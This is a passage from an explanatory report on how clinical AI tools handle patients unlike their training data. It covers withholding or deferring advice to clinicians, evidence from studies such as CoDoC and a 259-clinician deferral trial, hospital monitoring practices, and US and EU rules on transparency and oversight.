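The first paragraph gives clinicians the comparison with the training data that they asked for in interviews. The closest test of its effect is an experiment by Suresh and others, which Radensky and colleagues describe. In that experiment, information about a model's training data didn't improve people's accuracy on abnormal images, but it did make them less likely to follow wrong recommendations. Both can be true because someone who rejects a wrong recommendation may still not know the right answer.

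The last paragraph is there because clinicians often don't act on alerts. The review *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* describes a study in which 180 nurses and 107 other providers evaluated 362 sepsis alerts. Only 30% of the nurses and 9% of the providers said an alert had changed how they managed the patient. The review warns that staff may ignore even an accurate alert if it isn't connected to something they can do.

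Naming a person to call may suit junior doctors in particular. In the simulated ward study *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, junior physicians escalated their decisions more often than senior ones, and unsafe AI advice led to more escalation than safe advice. But advice from colleagues also persuaded a minority of physicians to follow an unsafe recommendation, so the radiologist should probably read the x-ray before hearing the tool's output.

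| Part of the message | Evidence behind it |
|---|---|
| What is unfamiliar | Interviews with clinicians, and the experiment by Suresh and others |
| The tool's record on such patients | Lay people guessing incomes, in the study by Behzad and colleagues |
| Counts instead of percentages | People screening skin images, in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* |
| What to do next | Indirect evidence from sepsis alerts and simulated intensive care |
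| The whole message | None |

The parts might also work against each other. A hurried doctor could read "60 of 100" as "probably pneumonia" and prescribe antibiotics without calling anyone. The figure would be wrong for her hospital if pneumonia were much rarer among the children she sees than among those in the test.

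## Should the tool withhold its advice?

The suggested message about the four-year-old's x-ray kept the tool's prediction and gave the doctor reasons to doubt it. The tool could instead show no prediction. Selective prediction means showing a model's output on some cases and withholding it on others, in the hope that clinicians do better with no advice than with bad advice.

### Fewer answers, fewer errors

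A tool that withholds its least reliable answers makes fewer mistakes on the cases it does answer, but it answers fewer of them. Two figures describe the trade-off:

$$\text{share answered} = \frac{\text{answers shown}}{\text{all cases}} \qquad \text{error rate} = \frac{\text{wrong answers shown}}{\text{answers shown}}$$

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, trace the idea of withholding a model's answer to work by Chow in 1970. Their model, which checks photographs from cameras in the Serengeti for animals, withheld its answer on 1,297 of about 150,000 photographs (under 1%). It was right on 97.8% of the rest. The withheld answers were right only 57.7% of the time, and guessing would score about 50%, so very little useful advice was lost.

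The trade-off can be worse when the tool withholds answers because a patient looks unfamiliar. In the invented hospital, 20 of 1,000 cases are unfamiliar, and a detector flags 65 cases, 16 of them correctly. If the tool is right for 90% of familiar patients and half of unfamiliar ones, withholding all 65 answers lowers the error rate of the answers it gives only from 10.8% to 10.2%, because unfamiliar patients are so rare. The withheld answers include 13 wrong ones and 52 right ones, since 49 of the flagged patients are familiar and the tool's advice for them is usually good.

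### Comparing the tool with the clinician

Selective prediction doesn't consider how well the clinician would do on the withheld cases. Learning to defer does. The system estimates who is more likely to be right and passes the case to the clinician if the answer is the clinician. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, give the ideal rule, which is to defer when

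$$P(m = y \mid x) \;\ge\; \max_k P(y = k \mid x)$$

Here x is the patient's data, y is the true diagnosis and m is the clinician's diagnosis. The left side is the clinician's chance of being right. The right side is the probability of the most likely diagnosis, which is also the best possible model's chance of being right.

If a selective tool requires an 80% chance of being right, it would withhold its answer about a patient when its chance is 70%, even from a junior doctor who is right 60% of the time on such patients. A tool trained to defer would decide that case itself. But it would defer to a specialist with a 95% chance of being right, even when its own chance was 90%.

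The ideal rule uses true probabilities, but a real system has to estimate them. The tool puts its own chance of being right about the four-year-old's x-ray at 95%, so the system would defer only to a radiologist whose chance it estimated at 95% or higher. Its estimate for the radiologist also comes from past cases. If those were all adults, the system can't have learned that a paediatric radiologist reads children's x-rays better than the tool does.

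Clinicians' accuracy also changes over the day. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which specificity (the share of healthy women correctly cleared) was 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. They built a system that tracks the clinician's recent results and defers to the clinician less when those results are poor. The system performed better than ordinary learning to defer, but the clinicians in the tests were simulated.

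### CoDoC and later tests

The best-known medical version is CoDoC. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, most of them at Google, described it in a 2022 preprint that *Nature Medicine* published in 2023. CoDoC works with an existing diagnostic tool without retraining it. It needs the tool's confidence score, the clinician's opinion and the confirmed diagnosis for each of a set of past cases. From these it estimates the range of scores in which clinicians have been more accurate than the tool, and it sends new cases in that range to clinicians.

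In a simulation on British mammograms, CoDoC deferred some cases to the usual pair of readers. Compared with having the pair read everything, this cut false positives by 25% and the readers' workload by 66%, with no loss of detected cancers. On chest x-rays for tuberculosis, CoDoC improved three of five commercial tools. For the other two, the researchers let CoDoC learn from the test answers, which a fair test would not allow. It still gained almost nothing, so no rule based on those tools' confidence scores could have helped much.

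CoDoC also did well at an American screening centre where the mammography tool had become less accurate. After the researchers retuned the deferral rule on only 40 local cases, the combination beat both the tool and the clinicians. That is encouraging for a hospital with a new scanner, which will soon have 40 cases, but retuning doesn't help the first patient of a new kind. CoDoC also bases its decision only on the confidence score, so it would treat a child's x-ray with a score of 95% like an adult's with the same score.

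These results come from past records and assume that clinicians would read a deferred case as they did before. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) used radiologists' real readings of 324 chest x-rays, made with and without AI help. Ordinary learning to defer, in which the AI either decides a case or leaves it to the radiologist, was right 92.0% of the time, the same as the AI alone and slightly below radiologists with AI help (92.3%). Adding a third choice, deferring to the radiologist but also showing the AI's output, raised accuracy to 97.5%, with radiologists handling 38% of the cases.

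However, a version of the rule that used only the disease in question, and no information about the patient, also reached 97.5%. The gain seems to have come from learning who is better at which disease. A rule like that can't adjust for an unfamiliar patient. The researchers also had to pool the readings of up to ten radiologists into one imaginary reader.

A similar division of labour appears in *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist for liver fibrosis staging*. Radiologists were better at recognising cirrhosis, and the model was better at recognising early scarring. Sharing the cases between them cut the need for a radiologist's assessment by 74% to 92%.

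### What 259 clinicians did

In their later study, Jabbour and colleagues tested the assumption behind these simulations, that a clinician who receives no advice on a case behaves as if there were no AI. They recruited 259 clinicians in nine US states. Most were hospital doctors, and some were physician assistants or nurse practitioners. The cases were 45 real patients with acute respiratory failure, who could have any combination of the same three causes as in the group's 2023 *JAMA* trial.

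Each clinician assessed nine patients and chose treatments: antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure, steroids for COPD. They assessed the first three patients without AI. For the other six, the tool gave each disease a score from 0 to 100. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every score. For the other 134, the message "the model defers to you" replaced the scores that were likely to do harm, and the patient's other scores stayed visible.

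The table covers only the predictions chosen for withholding, about nine in ten of which were wrong.

| Measure | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Correct diagnoses | 63% | 53% | 62% |
| Diseases missed | 39% | 44% | 46% |
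| Diseases diagnosed in error | 28% | 44% | 21% |

Wrong predictions had lowered treatment accuracy by 12 points, and withholding them recovered five of those points. This eliminated the increase in unneeded treatments but not the increase in missed ones. Out of 100 needed treatments, clinicians missed 31 without AI and 42 when the tool withheld its prediction. Jabbour and colleagues point out that in respiratory failure a missed treatment may do more harm than an unneeded one.

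The results for diagnosis are more favourable. Diagnostic accuracy, which the researchers had chosen in advance as the main outcome, returned almost to normal. Missed diseases rose from 39% to 46%, but that increase wasn't statistically significant, unlike the increase in missed treatments. So there is real but not overwhelming evidence that withholding advice does harm.

In an exploratory analysis, which the researchers didn't test for significance, the harm occurred mainly among clinicians who said they had never used a decision support tool. Their rate of missed treatments was 13 points higher with deferral than without AI, compared with 2 points for the 78 clinicians who had used one. Experience may teach clinicians what a deferral means. But the experienced group was also older and included more physicians, and the survey question would have counted old rule-based tools as well as AI.

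Clinicians always saw the patients without AI first, so tiredness could explain part of the rise in missed treatments. It probably isn't the main cause, because missed treatments fell slightly over the same survey when the AI's predictions were mostly right.

The larger limitation for unfamiliar patients is that the researchers used the known diagnoses to choose what to withhold, so the tool hid every wrong prediction and very few right ones. No detector does that. In the invented hospital, four out of five withheld answers were right. The condition was also common, and nothing suggests that these patients were outside the model's training distribution.

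### Why a deferral can sound like "no disease"

Suppose the screen shows a score of 85 for pneumonia, a score of 10 for COPD, and the message "the model defers to you" next to heart failure. A busy doctor may think the answer is pneumonia, even though the tool has given no assessment of heart failure.

Jabbour and colleagues suggest two reasons. She may take the deferral to mean that the tool found no heart failure. Or the visible score may bring pneumonia to mind more easily, which makes it seem more likely than heart failure, which has no score. A third possible reason, which they don't discuss, is that pneumonia already explains why the patient is breathless, so she has less cause to look for anything else.

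A brief instruction didn't prevent this. Before the tool appeared, every clinician in the deferral group had to tick a statement that the model "may or may not believe the patient has the condition".

### When a doubtful prediction is better than none

The study's figures allow a rough calculation of when a tool should withhold. Showing predictions that were mostly right raised treatment accuracy by 5 points, from 76% to 81%. Showing predictions that were mostly wrong lowered it by 12, and withholding those lowered it by 7. Assume that a deferral costs 7 points whether or not the hidden prediction was right. If q is the share of predictions that are right, showing them is better when

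$$5q - 12(1-q) > -7$$

which is true when q is above 29%. The same calculation for diagnoses uses a gain of 6 points, a loss of 10 and a cost of deferral of 1. The last column of the table shows what would happen if a clearer message made deferral cost nothing.

| Outcome | Show predictions if more than this share are right | The same, if deferral cost nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment | 29% | 71% |
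| Diagnosis | 56% | 63% |

If a tool is right half the time on unfamiliar patients, showing its prediction is better based on the treatment figures, but withholding it is better based on the diagnosis figures. The underlying estimates are uncertain, so the thresholds are approximate. Still, the gap between the columns suggests that how clinicians understand a deferral matters as much as the tool's accuracy.

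### Hide it, warn about it, or ask first

Bondi and colleagues compared several ways of presenting a deferral. They asked 198 people recruited online to look for animals in 80 photographs, all ones for which the model would have withheld its prediction. The researchers chose the photographs so that the model was right on exactly half. Each person saw some photographs with the model's prediction, some with a notice that the model had deferred, some with both and some with neither. The bottom row of the table is calculated from the averages the researchers report.

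| | No notice | Notice that the model deferred |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction hidden | 58.4% right | 61.9% right |
| Prediction shown | about 56% right | about 59% right |

The notice helped, perhaps because people concentrated harder on photographs they now knew were difficult. Showing them the model's prediction made them do worse, even alongside the notice. People and the model tended to get the same photographs wrong, so a wrong prediction usually reached someone who was already unsure. The researchers doubt that the exact pattern would hold for other tasks or for experts.

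Hiding everything therefore worked in this experiment, while hiding some predictions had mixed results among clinicians. The participants and tasks were very different, and so was what the tool hid. The wildlife model had only one answer to hide, whereas the respiratory tool hid one score and left others beside it, which encourages the doctor to compare them. If a patient is unlike the training data, all of the tool's scores for them are suspect, so it makes more sense to hide every score and state that the tool has not ruled out any disease.

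Hiding only the explanation and keeping the prediction looks like the weakest option. In the skin study by Xu and colleagues, removing GPT-4V's text would have prevented about a third of the drop in lay people's accuracy caused by wrong predictions. Physicians showed no clear difference, and heat maps made little difference in the *JAMA* trial. Hiding the explanation also removes the occasional absurd sentence that would have alerted the doctor.

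Showing the advice with a warning makes more sense when the tool has done well in tests on similar patients, as Lunit's software did on children. Without such a test, the warning has to counteract a prediction the doctor has already seen.

The last option is for the tool to ask for the clinician's view before showing anything. Unlike the others, this doesn't need a detector, so it offers some protection even when nobody knows that the patient is unfamiliar to the tool. Xu and colleagues classed fewer physicians as deferential when the physicians made their own diagnosis first. *From Tool to Teammate*, which reports a randomised trial of ways for clinicians to work with AI, recommends taking anchoring into account when designing these workflows.

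German breast screening has used this approach on a large scale. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed about 462,000 women. For 260,739 of them, at least one radiologist read the images with an AI tool. The tool tagged 57% of all examinations as normal and 1.5% as highly suspicious, and gave no prediction on the other 42% or so. When an examination was highly suspicious, the radiologist read the images first, and an alert appeared only if she had found nothing.

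Radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. With the tool, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women screened, compared with 5.7 without it, and called back slightly fewer women. The radiologists chose when to use the tool, so the researchers had to adjust for differences between the women screened with it and those screened without it. Several of the researchers work for the tool's manufacturer.

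The study tested the whole arrangement, so we can't tell how much the order of reading contributed. The "normal" tags also appeared before the radiologist read the images, and some radiologists switched to different software for examinations without a tag, so even a missing tag in a worklist can affect what clinicians do. The share of examinations left untagged depends on thresholds set with past data, which can go out of date, as they did in the British mammography test by Kelly and colleagues.

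*OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (Gao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a mathematical method for choosing among such options. The method learns from records of how people responded to different displays, then decides for each case whether to ask a person, what to show them and how to combine their answer with the AI's. A hospital could set the method to ask less often when its specialists are busy, without retraining anything. For unfamiliar patients, the difficulty is again the lack of records to learn from.

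For now, the most defensible choice for a patient unlike those in the tool's training data is probably to ask for the clinician's view first and then hide all of the tool's output, unless the tool has a good record on similar patients. The evidence for this judgment is indirect, because none of these experiments selected such patients.

### Who takes over?

Deferring to the clinician is useful only if the clinician can do the job. Sun and colleagues note that outside normal hours, the clinicians present may not be from the best specialty for the case. A tool that withholds its advice at night may leave a junior doctor to read a child's x-ray without help, so a hospital needs to decide on a fallback in advance.

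The best evidence here is for adding a second reader. In the British mammograms that Dvijotham and colleagues used, the first reader alone caught 62.7% of cancers and correctly cleared 92.8% of women without cancer. Two readers, with a third opinion where necessary, caught 67.6% and cleared 96.1%. But these were ordinary screening cases. If a disease is new to both readers, they may well make the same mistake, especially if the second can see the first's opinion, as was possible in this programme.

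Referral to a specialist is the natural choice when the tool's training data lacked similar patients but specialists have seen them before, as with the four-year-old or the man on dialysis. The evidence for referral is indirect. In the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and others, more experienced readers were better at resisting wrong suggestions. The main drawback is the time it takes. In the invented hospital, 65 of every 1,000 patients are flagged. If a specialist needs ten minutes for each, that is about 11 hours of work, three quarters of it spent on false flags.

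A written guideline is available at any hour, even when no colleague is. For a breathless patient, it could list the causes to check before treatment, including any on which the tool gave no advice. This might reduce the missed treatments that Jabbour and colleagues found, although they didn't test it. But guidelines are also based on studies of particular patients. For example, a guideline that used a standard intensive care score would probably overestimate the risk for people on dialysis.

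Sometimes the clinic can replace the tool's advice with a test. In tuberculosis screening, the x-ray is used only to decide who should have a sputum test. If an x-ray appears to differ from the tool's training images, the clinic can order the sputum test anyway, though some of these tests will be unnecessary. The sputum test's result doesn't depend on whether the x-ray resembles the training images.

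## What should hospitals, developers and regulators require?

When a patient differs from those in the training data, a clinic can replace the tool's advice with a sputum test only if someone has planned for that in advance. Developers and hospitals can prepare for such patients at every stage, from the first prototype to routine use. Most of the practices below are only recommendations, because researchers have rarely tested whether they protect patients.

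### Try edge cases with clinicians early

Developers can find senseless explanations cheaply by having clinicians work through difficult cases with a prototype. In *Designing for AI Explainability in Clinical Context*, Gruen, Chari and colleagues (2021) did this kind of study with endocrinologists, using a design prototype and a scenario about treating diabetes according to guidelines. The researchers found that clinicians needed several types of explanation, and that their approach revealed these needs early enough to change the design.

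For a diabetes tool, a difficult case might be a patient whose failing kidneys rule out metformin, the usual first drug. A session could go like this:

1. Ask clinicians which patients they would expect the tool to get wrong, and prepare a record for each.
2. Have a clinician decide on treatment before she sees the tool's output.
3. Show her the output and the explanation, and ask what she would do next.
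4. Write down everything that makes no sense to her, and find out whether it came from the model or from the explanation method.

A nephrologist would probably spot the problem with the invented dialysis patient at the third step. The developers could then add dialysis as an input or exclude patients on dialysis. The study by Gruen and colleagues supports using these sessions to learn what clinicians need, but it doesn't show that tools designed this way do less harm.

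### A confident error with a sensible explanation

The UK's medicines regulator, the MHRA, brought clinicians, regulators and data scientists together to discuss explanations in medical devices. *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (Alattal, Khoshravan Azar and colleagues, 2025) describes the group's four workshops, a small study of clinicians and the resulting recommendations. The group used 10,000 synthetic patient records to examine models that sort people into high and low risk of a heart attack.

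The workshops exposed some problems that the data scientists had missed. The data scientists considered their LIME charts simple, but the clinicians found them slow to interpret. A counterfactual display for one high-risk patient listed a lower age among the changes that would reduce the risk.

The most worrying example was a patient whom a neural network classed as high risk with 97% confidence, although he or she was actually low risk. The LIME explanation pointed to an age over 75, an irregular heart rhythm, kidney disease, a past stroke and a high weight. These are all real risk factors, so neither the explanation nor the confidence figure hinted at the error. The network's overall results give more reason for doubt, since only 43% of the people it classed as high risk really were. (It may have been right more often when it was this confident.)

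In the follow-up study, eight clinicians who had not attended the workshops each assessed ten synthetic patients. They made their own diagnosis first, then saw the network's answer with its confidence and an explanation. The network was right about eight of the ten. Before seeing its answers, the majority of clinicians were right about six, because they classed too many patients as high risk.

The majority disagreed with the network about six patients and switched to its answer for five of them. Accuracy improved, but in one case the clinicians changed a correct diagnosis to a wrong one. If the other four changes were corrections, as the paper implies, the majority got nine of the ten diagnoses right in the end. All eight clinicians said the explanations made them more confident.

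The study was tiny and had no group that saw the network's answers without explanations, so it can't show what the explanations contributed. The ten patients also came from the same synthetic dataset as the training data, so the study included two wrong predictions but no unfamiliar cases.

Alattal and colleagues recommend that developers choose simple models when these perform about as well as complex ones, and document the groups and situations in which a model does badly. They also recommend investigating every case in which a model is confident but wrong. They say clinicians should know what data a model was trained on, because a patient may have conditions missing from that data. This recommendation is the most relevant to patients unlike those in the training data, but the study didn't test it.

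### Test explanations on rare groups, and name the exclusions

Measuring a model's accuracy for a group of patients doesn't measure the quality of its explanations for that group. In the intensive care data that Balagopalan and colleagues used, a simple model built to explain the original model's predictions matched them less closely for one sex than for the other. Developers should therefore report the quality of explanations separately for each group, using a faithfulness test with a random baseline and a count of the explanations that clinicians think make no sense.

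Such a test is less informative when the group is small. If clinicians check the explanations for 30 dialysis patients and find none that are senseless, the true share of senseless explanations could still be as high as about 10% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). With 300 patients, the limit falls to 1%. A developer with only five such patients should report that the explanations are untested for this group.

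The tool's documentation should then name the patients it is not for. For the invented hospital model, the statement might read:

> We trained this model without any patients on long-term dialysis. It probably overestimates their risk of death, because it treats a high creatinine as a sign of new kidney failure. Do not use the risk estimate or the chart for these patients.

Software can enforce some exclusions. An x-ray tool for adults could read the patient's age from the record and show no result for a four-year-old. Unlike a detector of unfamiliar cases, this check gives no false flags if the recorded age is correct. The hospital would lose some good advice if the tool works well on children, as Lunit's does, so developers should revise exclusions when they have new test results. These measures are also only recommendations.

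### Run the tool silently, then agree on a fallback

In a silent run, the tool processes real patients' data, but the staff treating them don't see its output. The hospital compares the predictions with what happened and has clinicians read a sample of the explanations afterwards. This can reveal a problem such as the outdated threshold in the British mammography test before it affects anyone.

A silent run, in which clinicians don't see the tool's output, is less useful for finding rare kinds of patient. If one patient in 1,000 is of a certain kind, a silent run on 500 patients has a 39% chance of including at least one, and it takes about 3,000 patients to raise the chance to 95%. A silent run also can't show how clinicians will react to the tool.

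Before the tool goes live, the hospital should choose a fallback and put it in writing, with names and phone numbers for every shift. This too is only a recommendation, but staff probably couldn't follow a fallback that nobody had chosen.

### Log overrides, and some of the agreements

Once the tool is in use, the hospital can record each time a clinician overrides it, along with the reason and the patient's eventual diagnosis. It could also add a button marked "this explanation makes no sense", because even a single report can reveal a fault. With such a button, the doctor who saw AICare flag a digestive disease that the patient didn't have could have alerted the developers the same day.

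A log of overrides misses the wrong predictions that clinicians accept. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 predictions, 100 of them wrong, and clinicians override 40% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones. The log would contain 130 overrides, including 90 of correct predictions. The 60 wrong predictions that clinicians accepted would not appear in it. Reviewers should therefore also check a random sample of accepted predictions, about 7% of which would be wrong in this example.

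Reviewers should give priority to confident errors, as Alattal and colleagues suggest, and check whether the patients affected have something in common. Three wrong predictions about dialysis patients are more informative than three about unrelated patients. Alattal and colleagues also recommend continuing monitoring and feedback, but report no measurements of their effect.

### Rules in the United States

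The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. A 2016 law exempts some decision support software, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption. This version, issued on 29 January 2026, is final, but as guidance it isn't legally binding.

Software qualifies for the exemption only if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings. It must work with medical information and support a health professional's decision about care. It must also be intended to let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

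The x-ray tool in the four-year-old's case fails the first condition, so it is a medical device however good its explanations are. The invented hospital model uses blood values and might be exempt, but not if it is meant to guide urgent decisions, because the FDA considers a clinician in a hurry unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation.

To meet the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that developers provide:

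- the intended users and patient population
- a plain description of the data, so that clinicians can judge whether it represents their patients
- the results of validation studies, including groups for which performance is untested or highly variable
- relevant facts about the individual patient, including missing or unexpected input values

The last item comes close to a warning about an unfamiliar case, and would cover a note that a creatinine of 8.0 is far above any value in the training data. But the FDA doesn't recommend testing explanations on patients outside the intended population. An image or a combination of ordinary values can also be unfamiliar even when no single value looks unexpected.

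The fourth condition also depends on clinicians using the information. The FDA recognises that people over-rely on automated suggestions, especially under time pressure. In the *JAMA* trial, clinicians followed biased predictions even when heat maps exposed the fault, so being able to review the basis for a prediction doesn't guarantee independent judgment. Rules for text from language models may still change. *FDA seeks feedback on generative AI regulations* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the agency published a discussion paper on generative AI in August.

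A separate set of federal rules covers electronic health record software. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), the rules have required since January 2025 that users of certified software have access to 31 facts about any predictive tool it includes, such as a sepsis alert. These include the tool's intended population, training data, known risks and limits, and performance.

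The government is now dropping this requirement, often called the AI "model card", under a rule known as HTI-5. The rule's official text is *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), from ONC, the federal office for health information technology. ONC had proposed removing 34 of 60 certification criteria. The final rule removes only 14, but Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* that it still eliminates the model cards. The rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, except for some provisions that start on 1 January 2027, according to GAO's review for Congress, *Department of Health and Human Services*.

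The law firm Reed Smith reports that ONC justified the proposal partly by a lack of demonstrated clinical utility. That fairly describes the evidence. In the experiment by Suresh and others, information about training data made people less likely to follow wrong recommendations but no more accurate. Still, a doctor who wants to know whether a tool's training data included children has few other places to look. Hospitals can ask for this information in their purchase contracts, though a small hospital may have little power to insist.

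### Rules in the European Union

The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024, and its obligations take effect in stages. *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI* (Ankolekar, 2026) explains that many clinical AI tools will count as high-risk, particularly those that are regulated medical devices.

Article 13 of the Act, on transparency, requires developers of high-risk systems to supply instructions that state the intended purpose, the accuracy and the known or foreseeable circumstances that could create risks. Where relevant, the instructions must also describe how the system performs for the specific groups on whom it is meant to be used. Using an adult x-ray model on a child could count as foreseeable misuse, in which case the instructions should mention the risk.

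Article 14, on human oversight, requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limits, notice unexpected performance, interpret its output correctly and decide not to use it. They must also be aware of automation bias. An explanation that makes no sense for a patient unlike those in the training data could make all of this harder, but neither article specifically requires developers to test explanations on such patients.

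Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI's role in certain decisions that significantly affect them. The right applies only to systems on a particular list in the Act. That list includes emergency patient triage, but most diagnostic tools are high-risk under a separate category, medical devices. The right is therefore narrower than Ankolekar suggests in treating the Act as a legal basis for patients to ask for explanations of medical recommendations.

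Patients can also turn to Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which protects people from decisions based solely on automated processing. But most clinical AI falls outside it because a clinician usually makes the final decision. Ankolekar points out that human oversight, which should protect patients, can therefore weaken their claim to an explanation.

The table lists the status of each rule. The European Commission proposed delaying parts of the AI Act in November 2025, so hospitals should check which dates apply to their tools.

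| Rule | Status | Does it cover explanations on out-of-scope patients? |
|---|---|---|
| FDA guidance on decision support | Final since January 2026, not binding | Partly, through untested groups and unexpected inputs |
| US model cards | Required since January 2025, ending under HTI-5 | No, only the tool's population and limits |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | For medical devices, August 2027 in the original Act; the proposed delay runs to August 2028 at the latest | Indirectly, through foreseeable risks and human oversight |
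| AI Act, Article 86 | August 2026 in the original Act | Not specifically, and it leaves out most diagnostic devices |
| GDPR, Article 22 | In force since 2018 | Rarely, because a clinician usually decides |

### Should the law require explanations?

None of these rules settles whether every clinical AI tool should have to explain its outputs. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviewed 34 publications and found no consensus on this and no trend towards one.

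Supporters of requiring explanations argue that doctors can't exercise due diligence without them. A doctor is responsible for her decision, so she should know which factors produced the advice. If an unexplained output contradicts her diagnosis, she has no rational way to resolve the disagreement. She may also struggle to defend herself in court, whether she followed the tool or rejected it. Some fear that doctors will therefore follow the tool to avoid blame.

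Opponents reply that doctors already use things they can't fully explain. About half the recommendations in clinical guidelines rest on expert opinion without direct evidence, but doctors weigh them against everything else they know. Opponents argue that a court should ask whether the doctor acted reasonably, and that technical experts can examine the tool's training and validation records.

Blackman and Veerapen side with the opponents as long as a clinician makes the decision. They think the arguments do rule out unexplained systems that decide on their own. They also argue that a requirement would have a cost in performance. If E is the set of explainable models, F is the set of all models, and A(f) is the accuracy of model f, then

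$$\max_{f \in E} A(f) \le \max_{f \in F} A(f)$$

because E is part of F. The best explainable model can equal the best model overall but can't beat it.

The inequality holds for the best possible models, but developers have to work with the ones they can find. In the MHRA group's test, a random forest had an AUC of 0.96, logistic regression 0.90, and the neural network, the hardest of the three to interpret, 0.80. The argument also doesn't apply to heat maps or SHAP charts that developers add afterwards, because these don't change the predictions.

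Unfamiliar patients are a problem for both supporters and critics of explanations. Supporters cite a model for diabetic eye disease that outperformed specialists during its development but could not grade many images from a hospital in Thailand, where the lighting was poor. They argue that trial results transfer less reliably for AI than for drugs, so past performance isn't enough. But an explanation might not have helped much there, since heat maps were a poor guide to errors when Chapagai and colleagues tested them at new hospitals.

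Blackman and Veerapen answer that a doctor can compare her patient with the training population without any explanation of the output. This works for the four-year-old, whose age is obvious, but less well for a new scanner or bad lighting, and the doctor must be able to find out who was in the training data. One legal view in their review is that following a wrong prediction is negligent only if the reasons to depart from it were sufficiently obvious to a professional. A child's age would be an obvious reason only to a doctor who knows that the tool was trained on data from adults.

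For patients unlike those in a tool's training data, a legal duty to disclose the tool's limits and test results seems better supported than a duty to explain every output. Where a tool does show explanations, developers should have to test those too. But the case against mandatory explanations depends on clinicians being able to see which patients a tool was built for, and HTI-5 removes the federal requirement that gave American clinicians this information.
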